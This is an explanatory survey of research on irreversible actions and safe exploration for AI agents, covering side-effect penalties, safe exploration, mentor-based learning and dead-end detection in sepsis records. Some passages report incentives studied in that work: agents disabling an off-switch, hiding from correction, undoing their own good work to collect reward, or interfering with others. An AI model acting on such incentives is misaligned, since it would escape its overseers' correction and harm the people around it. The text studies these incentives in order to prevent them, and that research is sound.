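A planner can wrongly conclude that an action can't be undone. In one domain, every action was reversible in all reachable states, but the planner found exceptions in impossible states that it had failed to exclude. Daum and colleagues had limited success when they looked for undo plans that worked in only some states. Most of the plans they found with their main method worked in half the cases.

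They also tested 35 operations for managing servers and storage on Amazon's cloud. An earlier tool by Ingo Weber and colleagues had checked the same operations in three seconds, but it examined only some possible states, so it could miss one where an operation was irreversible. People also had to add conditions missing from the model. The new method took about 15 seconds, found those conditions itself and classified every operation correctly. Only creating an autoscaling group was irreversible, though it was rectifiable.

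### Too strict and too weak

Much useful work is irreversible. Every Sokoban push that Daum and colleagues tested failed their universal test, so an agent limited to actions that can always be undone could not make any of those pushes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that must make an omelette. A rule against making the starting state unreachable would stop the agent from breaking the eggs, however valuable the omelette.

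An action can also wrongly appear reversible when the model is incomplete, as in the truck problem without its fuel facts. For example, restarting a cloud server may overwrite settings that the available commands cannot restore, and a planner can miss this if its model omits those settings. Learned estimates of reversibility, and the labels that developers attach to software tools, can be wrong for the same reason.

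Rectifiability also assumes that extra true facts never matter. This may hold for the present goal but not for a later one, for example if a later user wants the film not to be rewound.

Even when an agent is guaranteed to be able to undo an action, there may be no limit on how many steps that takes. In the shopping example of Canonaco and colleagues, when the agent tries to recover from a placed order, an item may become unavailable before the agent can put it back in the cart. The agent must then search again, and this could happen any number of times.

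Canonaco and colleagues checked 1,871 benchmark actions, many of which have uncertain outcomes. For 383, they found a recovery that takes at most two actions. For another 506, they found a recovery that is certain to succeed eventually but has no limit on the number of actions it may take; 504 of these came from one aviation domain. They proved 158 irreversible and could not classify 813. The tests considered only the variables in each action's preconditions, so a wider search might find shorter recoveries.

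### When the next goal is unknown

An agent that does not know its next goal needs to consider which options an action closes. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains that this uncertainty often arises because designers correct an agent's reward function, which scores its behaviour, after seeing a mistake. If a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine, the correction comes too late to prevent the damage.

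Two methods address this by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward. Krakovna and colleagues' method, relative reachability, measures how much harder it has become to reach other states. They first define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies π of E[γᴺ]

where *N* is the number of steps that π takes to reach *y*, E is the expected value, and the discount γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, *R*(*x*; *y*) is the best achievable probability of ever reaching *y*. It is 0 exactly when *x* is a dead end for the goal of reaching *y*.

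The penalty compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s*′, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

The sum covers every state *y*, and |*S*| is the number of states. The agent receives its usual reward minus β × *d*, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The agent can therefore still break eggs for a large enough reward, but it does not break a vase just to take a slightly shorter route.

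Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. For each one, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state *s* if it takes action *a* first, with later rewards discounted. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

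scale(*s*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

new reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

where *R* is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### A vase on a small grid

Suppose an agent has to cross this grid, and stepping onto the vase breaks it:

| start | vase | goal |
|---|---|---|
| floor | floor | floor |

There are 11 states: five with the vase intact, because the agent cannot stand on its square without breaking it, and six with the vase broken. For relative reachability, let γ be 1. For AUP, let the discount be 0.9 and use two auxiliary rewards, one point for each time step with the vase intact and one for each time step spent on the square below it. The penalties for the agent's first step are:

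| First step | States made unreachable | Relative reachability penalty | AUP penalty | AUP penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| down, to go round the vase | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| right, through the vase | 5 | 5/11 ≈ 0.45 | 9.81 | 0.57 |

Breaking the vase lowers the first auxiliary value from 10 to 1. Either move raises the second value from 7.29 to 8.1, because it brings the agent closer to the square below the vase. AUP penalises this gain as well, so the harmless route also gets a small penalty.

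A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state is the same for every irreversible action. Krakovna and colleagues show the problem in a grid where a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing the box aside and pushing it into a corner both prevent an exact return, so both receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route, which puts the box in the corner. Relative reachability penalises the corner push more because it rules out more states.

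However, the penalty grows more slowly than the damage. Suppose 100 vases stand on shelves and the agent breaks them one at a time. With γ equal to 1, the first breakage rules out half of all states, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. The penalty for the first vase is therefore slightly larger than the penalties for the other 99 combined.

### Objections to the penalties

**The agent may interfere with others.** If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, whoever causes it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test grids, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent takes the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. This incentive disappears if the baseline is instead what would have happened if the agent had never acted.

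Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing may lead it to undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt can collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once.

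**The penalty may miss delayed effects.** In another test, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. With a discount of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points under an auxiliary reward of one point per step. But an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. The version of AUP without a model of the environment failed this test. A remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction after each choice and compare the results, but this requires a model.

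One objection to penalizing gains in an agent's options as well as losses is that gains should not count as harm. Turner and colleagues reply that an agent also gains options by avoiding shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding from the people trying to correct it.

**Nobody knows which auxiliary rewards to choose.** Turner and colleagues chose them at random, and as few as five produced cautious behaviour. They suggest that an agent's ability to pursue one goal usually correlates with its ability to pursue others. Their evidence comes from five small grids with at most 20 steps per episode. The agent learned its auxiliary values over 6,000 episodes, taking random actions in the first 4,000, so it could make irreversible mistakes many times before its final test.

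Too strong a penalty can also keep the agent from finishing its task. In those grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty divided by the scale was exactly 1. The agent's reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

Krakovna and colleagues report that both methods avoided interference, undoing and the box problem when they compared each action with inaction and accounted for delayed effects. They do not claim a complete solution, because there may be other bad incentives they did not consider.

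### Later versions

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding the agent for remaining able to complete possible later tasks. The paper shows that the basic version of this reward brings back the incentive to interfere. The agent gains by preventing events that would normally close some options, even when it has no task of its own.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's *Q*-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent operates, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after a finite number of observations. The guarantee is most useful when the agent can continue after a mistake, because a low average rate does not prevent a single irreversible failure.

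## What can be guaranteed when the agent does not know the rules in advance?

Turner and colleagues' agent learned its auxiliary values over thousands of practice episodes, and the environment was reset after each one. Another agent may get only one attempt in an environment whose rules it does not know. It can learn what an action does by trying it, but if the action leads to a dead end, it can no longer recover by the time it learns this.

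### Two levers

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments that look identical at the start. We can picture each one as a room with two levers, A and B. In the first room, pulling A earns one point every time, but pulling B once leaves the agent in a state where it never earns anything again. In the second room, the effects of A and B are swapped. In this example, the agent can also do nothing, which is harmless but earns nothing.

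Until the agent pulls a lever, it observes the same things in both rooms. So whatever method it uses, it has the same probability *p*ᴬ of pulling A first in both rooms, and the same probability *p*ᴮ of pulling B first. The chance of ruin is *p*ᴮ in the first room and *p*ᴬ in the second, and the chance of finding the good lever is *p*ᴬ in the first and *p*ᴮ in the second.

| What the agent does | Ruin if B is fatal | Ruin if A is fatal | Finds the good lever if B is fatal | Finds the good lever if A is fatal |
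|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls A | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin to choose a lever | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pulls a random lever with probability 2%, otherwise nothing | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Never pulls a lever | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To keep the risk of ruin at or below *x* in both rooms, the agent needs *p*ᴬ ≤ *x* and *p*ᴮ ≤ *x*. Its chance of earning anything is then at most *x* in either room, and it does nothing forever with probability at least 1 − 2*x*, which is 98% when *x* is 1%. In Kosoy's original version the agent must choose, so the risk of ruin is at least 50% in one of the rooms.

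Researchers usually judge a learning agent by its regret, the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. Here the long-run loss per step is at least 1 − *p*ᴬ in the first room and 1 − *p*ᴮ in the second. These bounds add up to at least 1, so every method loses at least half a point per step in at least one of the rooms, however long it runs.

Most theoretical guarantees for learning agents avoid the problem by assuming that the environment has no fatal actions or that it resets after each episode. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from the state it has reached. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent counts as successful by this measure even after it has reached an unrecoverable state, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Kosoy adds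 that an algorithm with such a guarantee for a wide enough range of environments eventually enters every trap it encounters.

### A prior belief about the environment

If the agent has good reason to believe that B is the fatal lever with probability 99%, it can pull A at an average risk of 1%. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) develops this idea for an agent that starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities with every observation.

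They define safety as the ability to get home. Suppose that someone may recall the agent at a random time *T*, when it is in state *S*ᵀ. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy ρ such that

E[Pr(ρ leads from *S*ᵀ to the home state)] ≥ δ

where the average covers both the possible environments and the random outcomes within each one. For a robot helicopter that is learning to fly, this means that it can land safely with probability at least δ whenever the experiment ends.

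The same return policy has to work in all the environments. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent can travel to a place from which the way home leads through U in one of two equally likely environments and through L in the other. A way home always exists, but the agent has to guess which one it is, so the return journey poses the same problem as the two levers.

Averaging the possible environments into a single model can hide the risk of a dead end. Suppose the agent must pass through a door to get home. In one environment the door opens at the first push, and in the other it never opens. If both are equally likely, the agent has a 50% chance of getting home. In the averaged model, each push works half the time, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get home eventually.

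Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. They therefore use the average model, corrected so that it never overestimates safety. For each action, the correction adds up how far the true probability of each outcome falls, on average, below its probability in the average model. The correction for each push on the door is 0.5, made up of 0.25 for the outcome "opens" and 0.25 for "stays shut". This reduces the estimated chance of getting home to 0, so the agent will refuse to go through the door at any safety level above 0, although it would get home half the time. The method is fast enough for grids of up to 50 by 100 squares.

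The guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. An agent that is 99% sure lever A is safe and pulls it is 0.99-safe by this definition, even if it is in the room where A is fatal. If the prior does not include the true environment, the guarantee does not apply. People can write a reasonable prior for the slopes in a landscape, but in an open environment the dangerous rule may be one that nobody thought to include. Computing the updated probabilities also becomes intractable in complex environments, which is why *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) takes a different approach.

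### A safe place to start

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) consider an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. Every state *s* has an unknown safety value *r*(*s*), and the agent must avoid states where this value is below a threshold *h*. It can take noisy measurements of the value in the states it visits. It starts in a small set of states it knows to be safe.

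To make progress, the agent needs to know something about a state before it enters it. Turchetta and colleagues assume that safety changes gradually, by at most *L* per unit of distance. If *l*(*s*′) is a reliable lower estimate for a state *s*′ that the agent already considers safe, then another state *s* is safe whenever

*l*(*s*′) − *L* × distance(*s*, *s*′) ≥ *h*.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the lower estimate at one spot is 3, and safety changes by at most 0.5 per metre. Then everything within six metres of that spot is safe.

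Their algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a new state only if the state passes this test and the agent can reach it and return through states that also pass. It measures the most uncertain of the permitted states that could enlarge the safe region.

The theorem requires bounded measurement noise and a safety function that is smooth in a specified technical sense. The agent must also be able to travel between any two of its starting states without leaving the starting set. For any chosen failure probability *q*, the algorithm then has two properties:

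- With probability at least 1 − *q*, every state it visits is safe.
- With probability at least 1 − *q*, after finitely many measurements it has found every state that any method could safely reach and verify to within an accuracy of ε, and has wrongly included none.

The number of measurements needed is at most the smallest *t* for which *t*/(β*ₜ*γ*ₜ*) ≥ *CN*/ε². Here *N* is the number of safely reachable states, β*ₜ* sets the width of the error margins, γ*ₜ* is the most that *t* measurements can reveal about the safety function, and *C* depends on the noise. The agent needs more measurements when the function is less smooth.

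Turchetta and colleagues tested the SafeMDP algorithm on a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The area contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without entering the crater. A version that ignored the need for a way back soon got stuck, while one that ignored the slopes drove over the crater's rim and later attempted an unsafe climb.

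The theorem's error margins would have made the rover extremely cautious, so these runs used much narrower margins and do not test the theorem. The researchers chose margins to make each step safe rather than the whole run, and they had to tune the assumed smoothness of the terrain.

Gradual change is a reasonable assumption for hillsides, though a narrow crevasse would violate it. The assumption does not help with the levers, because the agent cannot learn anything about B from what it measures at A. The method allows for ignorance about danger, but the agent must know in advance what its actions will do.

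### Someone to ask

In Kosoy's solution, the agent can delegate any decision to an advisor, whose action then takes effect as if the agent had chosen it. The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best reward still attainable in the long run, and takes an optimal action with probability above some minimum ε. The agent has a finite list of *N* hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour.

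With two levers, the agent needs to ask the advisor only once. If the advisor pulls A, the agent can rule out the room where A is fatal, because the advisor would not pull it there. In general, the algorithm picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before taking an action, it delegates to the advisor if any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. It picks again from time to time, and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

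Suppose that rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, so that roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. Kosoy proves that for γ close enough to 1, the regret in every environment on the list is less than

*C* × [*N*⁶ ln *N* × (1/ε + *k*) × (*t* + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

on a scale where 1 is the most the agent could lose. Here *C* is a constant, *k* is the number of actions, and *t* measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The number of delegations grows roughly in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the average loss therefore falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations rises about tenfold.

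The agent can eventually perform much better than its advisor, who may choose well only occasionally but must never make a fatal mistake. The true environment must also be on the list, and the bound grows slightly faster than *N*^1.5 for a list of *N* environments, so a long list weakens the guarantee.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model does not require a list of environments. The agent faces a new situation at each of *T* steps and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving all *T* steps. The agent never observes the probabilities. It relies on an assumption called local generalization: if the agent takes the mentor's action from situation *x*′ in situation *x*, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's own by at most *L* times the distance between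 *x* and *x*′.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, then in the worst case the mentor is certain to survive while the agent's chance of survival approaches zero. Their proof places the situations on a line and divides the line into many short sections. The safe action in each section is independent of the others, so the agent learns the safe action for only one section from each question.

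Suppose that *L* is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, with 31,623 sections. It has to guess in about 97% of the sections, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most about 1 in 63,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 2%.

A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. For example, if a mentor always brakes when an obstacle is closer than a fixed distance, the agent can estimate that distance by asking a few questions. The theorem covers two cases. In the first, the set of possible mentor policies has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, and the situations are not too concentrated in any one region. In the second, the situations can be distributed in any way, but the set of policies must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure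 of complexity. In both cases, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of survival shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) × log *T*, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor also falls to zero.

An agent could meet this standard without achieving anything useful, and the 2024 paper left open whether it could also earn a high reward. The 2025 paper shows that it can. Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that is never reset, in an environment where some actions are irreversible. They let the agent and the mentor start from the same state and compare their total rewards on separate runs, so an agent that ruins itself keeps losing ground. Under the same conditions on the mentor's policy, and if copying the mentor in similar states leads to similar results, the regret is at most of order

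*L* × *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) × (*d* log *T* + 1/σ)

where σ is smaller the more concentrated the states can be. The number of questions grows with the same power of *T*. Both therefore become negligible per step as *T* increases.

The algorithm runs an ordinary learning method and checks each action before taking it. If the agent has seen the mentor take that action in a sufficiently similar state, it goes ahead; otherwise it asks the mentor. The agent never has to try a fatal action to learn that the action is fatal.

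The rate of improvement falls sharply as the number of dimensions, *n*, increases. If the states stay within a region of fixed size, *T* must grow by a factor of 2^(2*n*+2) to halve the bound on how often the agent asks. That factor is 16 for one dimension and over four million for ten. Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar states, complete observation of the current state, and a known set of policies that includes the mentor's.

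Hospitals and vehicle operators may be able to provide a mentor, since people already supervise such work. The mentor has to answer before the agent acts, and the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor does not know which lever is fatal, asking is no better than guessing. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build the application if no reliably safe mentor exists.

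### Two directions of model error

An agent may also learn a model from past experience and then run a planner on it. Different errors in the model undermine different conclusions, so whether the agent can rely on the result depends on the conclusion it draws.

Let *W* be the set of transitions possible in the world, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting state. Let *M* be the set of transitions in the model. If *M* contains everything in *W*, and the model has no route from state *s* to the goal, then *s* is a dead end in the world, because any real route to the goal would also exist in the model. A relaxation is a sound test for the same reason.

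For a recovery plan, the condition is reversed. If every transition in the plan is in *W* and each action has only one outcome, then each action works in the world and leads to the state the plan predicts, so the agent reaches the safe state. Transitions missing from the model make no difference, because the plan does not use them.

| Error in the model | A conclusion that a state is a dead end | A recovery plan |
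|---|---|---|
| No error | correct | works |
| Some real transitions are missing | may be wrong | works |
| Some transitions are not real | correct | may fail |
| Both | may be wrong | may fail |

To meet both conditions for every state, a model must match the world exactly, which a model learned from limited experience rarely does. Such a model can still be right about a particular state if its errors do not affect the routes from that state. When outcomes are uncertain, a recovery plan is reliable only if the model also includes every possible outcome of the plan's actions.

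Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, learn two models from the same data. The one they call sound contains only transitions that are certain to be real, so its plans work. The one they call complete has a plan whenever the real world has one. Soundness means something different for a dead-end detector, which is sound if it raises no false alarms. A detector based on the complete model is sound in this sense, but one based on the sound model can raise false alarms.

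The two models differ most before the agent has seen any examples. At that point, the sound model has no usable actions, so a detector based on it flags every state that is not already a goal. In the complete model, every action is always applicable and might achieve anything, so a detector based on it flags nothing. With enough examples, both models converge to the true one. Until then, an agent can treat a state as recoverable if the sound model has a way back, as a dead end if the complete model has no route to the goal, and as unknown otherwise.

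Successful actions improve both models, but the complete model also needs examples of failed actions, because only a failure shows that an action has a requirement. Collecting these examples is acceptable only if a failed attempt does no harm.

### Learning from successful runs

Safe action-model learning produces the first kind of model, in which every transition is real. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, assume that the agent may not experiment at all. It receives only records of plans that other agents or people have carried out successfully, including the complete state before and after each action. For each action, it learns the following:

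- The preconditions are all the facts that were true every time someone took the action.
- The effects are all the changes that someone observed when the action was taken.

In one example, a truck starts in A and a package is in B. The truck drives to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it. After this one run, the model requires the package to be in B before the truck can drive from A to B, and to be on the truck before it can drive from B to C. Both requirements are unnecessary, and another run with the package elsewhere removes them.

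The learned preconditions always include the real ones, because every successful use of an action must have satisfied them. An action applicable in the model is therefore applicable in the world. The model also predicts the resulting state correctly, even if the records never revealed one of the action's effects. For example, if driving always switches on the headlights, but they were already on in every recorded drive, the model does not list this effect. However, it requires the headlights to be on before a drive, so they are on afterwards in both the model and the world.

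Every plan that the model produces will therefore work, but the model may have no plan for some solvable tasks. Stern and Juba prove that the agent will find a plan for at least a share 1 − ε of new solvable tasks, with probability at least 1 − *q*, if it has seen at least

*m* = (2 ln *d* × |*A*| / ε) × (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*| / *q*))

successful runs. Here |*A*| is the number of actions, |*X*| is the number of variables, and *d* is the largest number of values a variable can have. The new tasks must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The truck example has two variables, one with three values and one with four, and 12 actions. With ε and *q* both at 5%, about 7,300 runs are enough.

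The guarantee does not extend to claims that a task is unsolvable. If a share μ of new tasks is solvable, and the agent fails to find a plan for a share ε of those, the probability that a task is solvable when the agent finds no plan is

εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ).

If 90% of tasks are solvable and ε is 5%, 31% of the agent's "no plan" answers are wrong. Reducing that share to 1% requires an ε of about 0.1%, which raises the bound for the truck example to more than 320,000 runs. Even then, the agent has an error rate across many tasks, whereas a certificate proves that one particular task has no plan.

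The records also contain little information about dead ends, since a run that reached its goal cannot have passed through a dead end for that goal. An agent that strays from the recorded routes may be unable to find a plan with its model, either because it is in a dead end or because no recorded run used the available actions in a similar state.

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, reduce the data needed by learning general actions, such as "drive any truck from one place to another", so that what the agent learns about one truck applies to all of them. They prove that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the potential size of the general model and does not depend on the number of objects. In tests on 12 planning domains, one or two runs were enough to recover the true model. They also prove that the learned model allows every plan allowed by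 any model that the same records show to be safe, so it rules out valid plans only because the data are limited.

These results assume that each action has only one outcome, that the agent observes every relevant fact, and that preconditions are simple lists of facts. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses designed for robots. If the records omit a fact that matters, such as whether a bridge can bear a loaded truck, the learned preconditions will omit it too, and a plan can fail.

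### Models that predict an average

Neural world models, which learn from data such as video to predict the results of actions, can make both kinds of error at once. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that can try to cross a patch of thin ice. Half the time it reaches the other side, and half the time it falls through and can't get out.

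Training usually minimises the squared error of the prediction, so the model learns to predict the average outcome. If 1 represents a crossing and 0 a fall, it predicts 0.5. This adds a transition to a state that never occurs and leaves out both real transitions. The model would make the same prediction in an environment where the agent always ends up in a state represented by 0.5 and never falls, so a planner that relies on this prediction alone cannot distinguish the safe environment from the dangerous one.

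In the example, the direct route takes 10 steps without a fall, the detour takes 20, and a fall uses up all 50 steps of the episode. The detour is better because the direct route averages 30 steps once falls are included. A planner that uses only the average outcome doesn't account for the fall, so it crosses the ice.

Chowdhury and colleagues keep the existing world model and add a component that samples eight possible futures for each plan. They also replace the usual measure of distance to the goal with a learned estimate of travel time that can differ by direction. With a symmetric estimate, if falling into the water takes one step, climbing out takes at most one step too, so a fall can never seem to add more than one step to the journey. The new estimate rises for journeys that the recorded episodes don't suggest are short. No recorded agent climbed out of the water, so the estimated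 time from there to the goal becomes long. The complete planner had the highest average success rate in tests on nine tasks.

This approach reduces the risk but does not guarantee safety. The recorded episodes have to include falls, and a way out that nobody used will look as if it does not exist. Rare accidents are also easy to miss. If the chance of falling is 5%, eight sampled futures will contain no fall about two thirds of the time, even if they are sampled with exactly the right probabilities. The researchers also used positions logged by the simulator to identify moments when a random outcome could occur, and gave those moments extra weight in training.

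## How well do learned detectors recognise dead ends?

A learned model of the world can leave out rare accidents, as the thin-ice example showed. An agent can also learn directly from outcomes which states end in failure, without using a model. A detector learned this way needs no description of the actions and runs quickly. But it may raise false alarms as well as miss dead ends, so researchers have to measure how often it is wrong.

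### Dead ends as values

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers environments where an agent keeps acting for some time after a fatal mistake before the episode ends. If there are many such dead ends and the rewards are far away, ordinary exploration can take too many steps to be practical. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues therefore add a second value function, which ignores the task's rewards and estimates only the risk of failure.

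Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, develop the theory for agents that learn from existing records. Every episode must be able to end, either well or badly. The agent receives −1 if the episode ends badly and 0 for everything else, and later rewards are not discounted. The value of action *a* in state *s* is then

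*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) [*r*(*s*′) + max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where *T* gives the probability of each next state *s*′, and *r*(*s*′) is −1 if *s*′ is a failure and 0 otherwise. After the episode ends, all values are 0.

Suppose a rover has to reach its base, and a crater on the way is too steep to climb out of. The rover can keep driving inside the crater, but at each step its battery has a 30% chance of running out.

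| State | Action | Possible results | Value | Cap on probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crater | drive | battery empty 30%, still in the crater 70% | −1 | 0% |
| Ridge | descend | base 90%, crater 10% | −0.1 | 90% |
| Ridge | slide | base 20%, crater 80% | −0.8 | 20% |
| Camp | climb | ridge | −0.1 | 90% |
| Camp | cross the river | base 50%, swept away 50% | −0.5 | 50% |

In the crater, *Q* = 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × *Q*, so *Q* = −1, however slowly the battery drains. With a discount of 0.9 per step, *Q* would be about −0.81, and it would be closer to 0 if the rover took longer to fail.

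A state's best value is −1 exactly when the state is a dead end. Every episode from a dead end ends badly, so the total reward is always −1. Conversely, no value is below −1, so an average can equal −1 only if every possible result is either a failure or another state with value −1. The same applies to each of those states, so the agent can never reach a good ending.

With the sign reversed, the value is the lowest achievable probability of failure after taking the action. Climbing to the ridge does not lead to failure or straight into a dead end, but its value is −0.1 because even the best way down has a 10% chance of failure.

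The exploration rule caps each action's probability at 1 + *Q*. If an action leads to failure or a dead end with probability 80%, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. The cap limits the risk but does not minimise it. On the ridge, an agent that slides as often as the rule allows enters the crater 24% of the time, compared with 10% if it always descends. The caps in a state can also add up to less than 100%, as they do in the crater, so the agent has to exceed at least one of them.

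These results hold for the true values, which the agent has to estimate. If it stores a separate value for every action, an action it has never tried keeps its starting value, so it looks fatal if values start at −1 and harmless if they start at 0. A neural network instead generalises from similar states, and its estimate can be too high or too low.

### The sepsis study

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues applied the method to hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, of whom 1,881 died. The records contain 44 measurements, grouped into four-hour periods, and 25 possible treatments. Each treatment combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

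One neural network summarises the patient's history as a state. A second estimates the values described above, with death as the bad ending. A third is trained with a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, so it estimates the best chance of recovery and serves as a check on the second. The researchers trained the networks on 75% of the patients and tested them on 20%.

A treatment gets a red flag if its estimated chance of death is at least 25% and its estimated chance of recovery is at most 75%. A state gets one if the median estimates for all 25 treatments pass the same thresholds. The table shows how often the test patients had red flags:

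| Hours before the end of the record | State flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors | Treatment flagged, patients who died | Treatment flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Four hours before the end, the state flag was up for about 62 of the 282 test patients who died and eight of the 2,660 who survived. Among patients who died, 32.6% had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

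The flags help predict which patients will die, but that is weaker evidence of dead ends than it seems. The eight flagged patients who survived were not in dead ends, so their flags were false alarms. Nobody knows whether another treatment would have saved the 62 who died. The records therefore can't show how many of those 62 flags were correct, or how many dead ends the detector missed.

The thresholds are also far from the theoretical definition. A state is a dead end only if its best treatment has a value of −1, whereas a red flag requires only a median treatment value of −0.25. The researchers used the median because the networks can be badly wrong about treatments that rarely appear in the data. But a patient with one good treatment and 24 bad ones could get a red flag. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends or using them to deny treatment.

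Fatemi and colleagues also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, aligning their records at the first flag. The two groups' estimates were similar before the flag and diverged after it. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, and the treatments given had lower values than the five best options. They suggest that treatment may have contributed to the decline. However, doses also rose sharply during those hours, as we would expect if doctors had noticed the patients getting worse. It is hard to separate these explanations using observational records.

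Other features of the study may make its results look better than they would be in use. The researchers chose the thresholds from histograms that appear to show the test patients. The study's "deaths" include cases where the hospital withdrew life support, so the networks may have partly learned to predict when staff and families would stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to assess its advice.

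### Earlier warnings

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) makes the warnings more cautious. Its networks estimate the distribution of outcomes for each treatment, and the detector averages only the worst fraction α of those outcomes. If death scores −1 and survival 0, a treatment with a 5% chance of death has an ordinary value of −0.05. With α at 10%, deaths make up half of the worst outcomes, so the cautious value is −0.5.

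The researchers also added a penalty that lowers the estimates for treatments missing from the data. They tested both changes on 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer database. They measured the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for a detector that ranks every patient who died above every survivor. The original method scored 0.66, either change alone raised this to about 0.77, and both together raised it to 0.79. The new detector also gave its first warning ten hours earlier on average.

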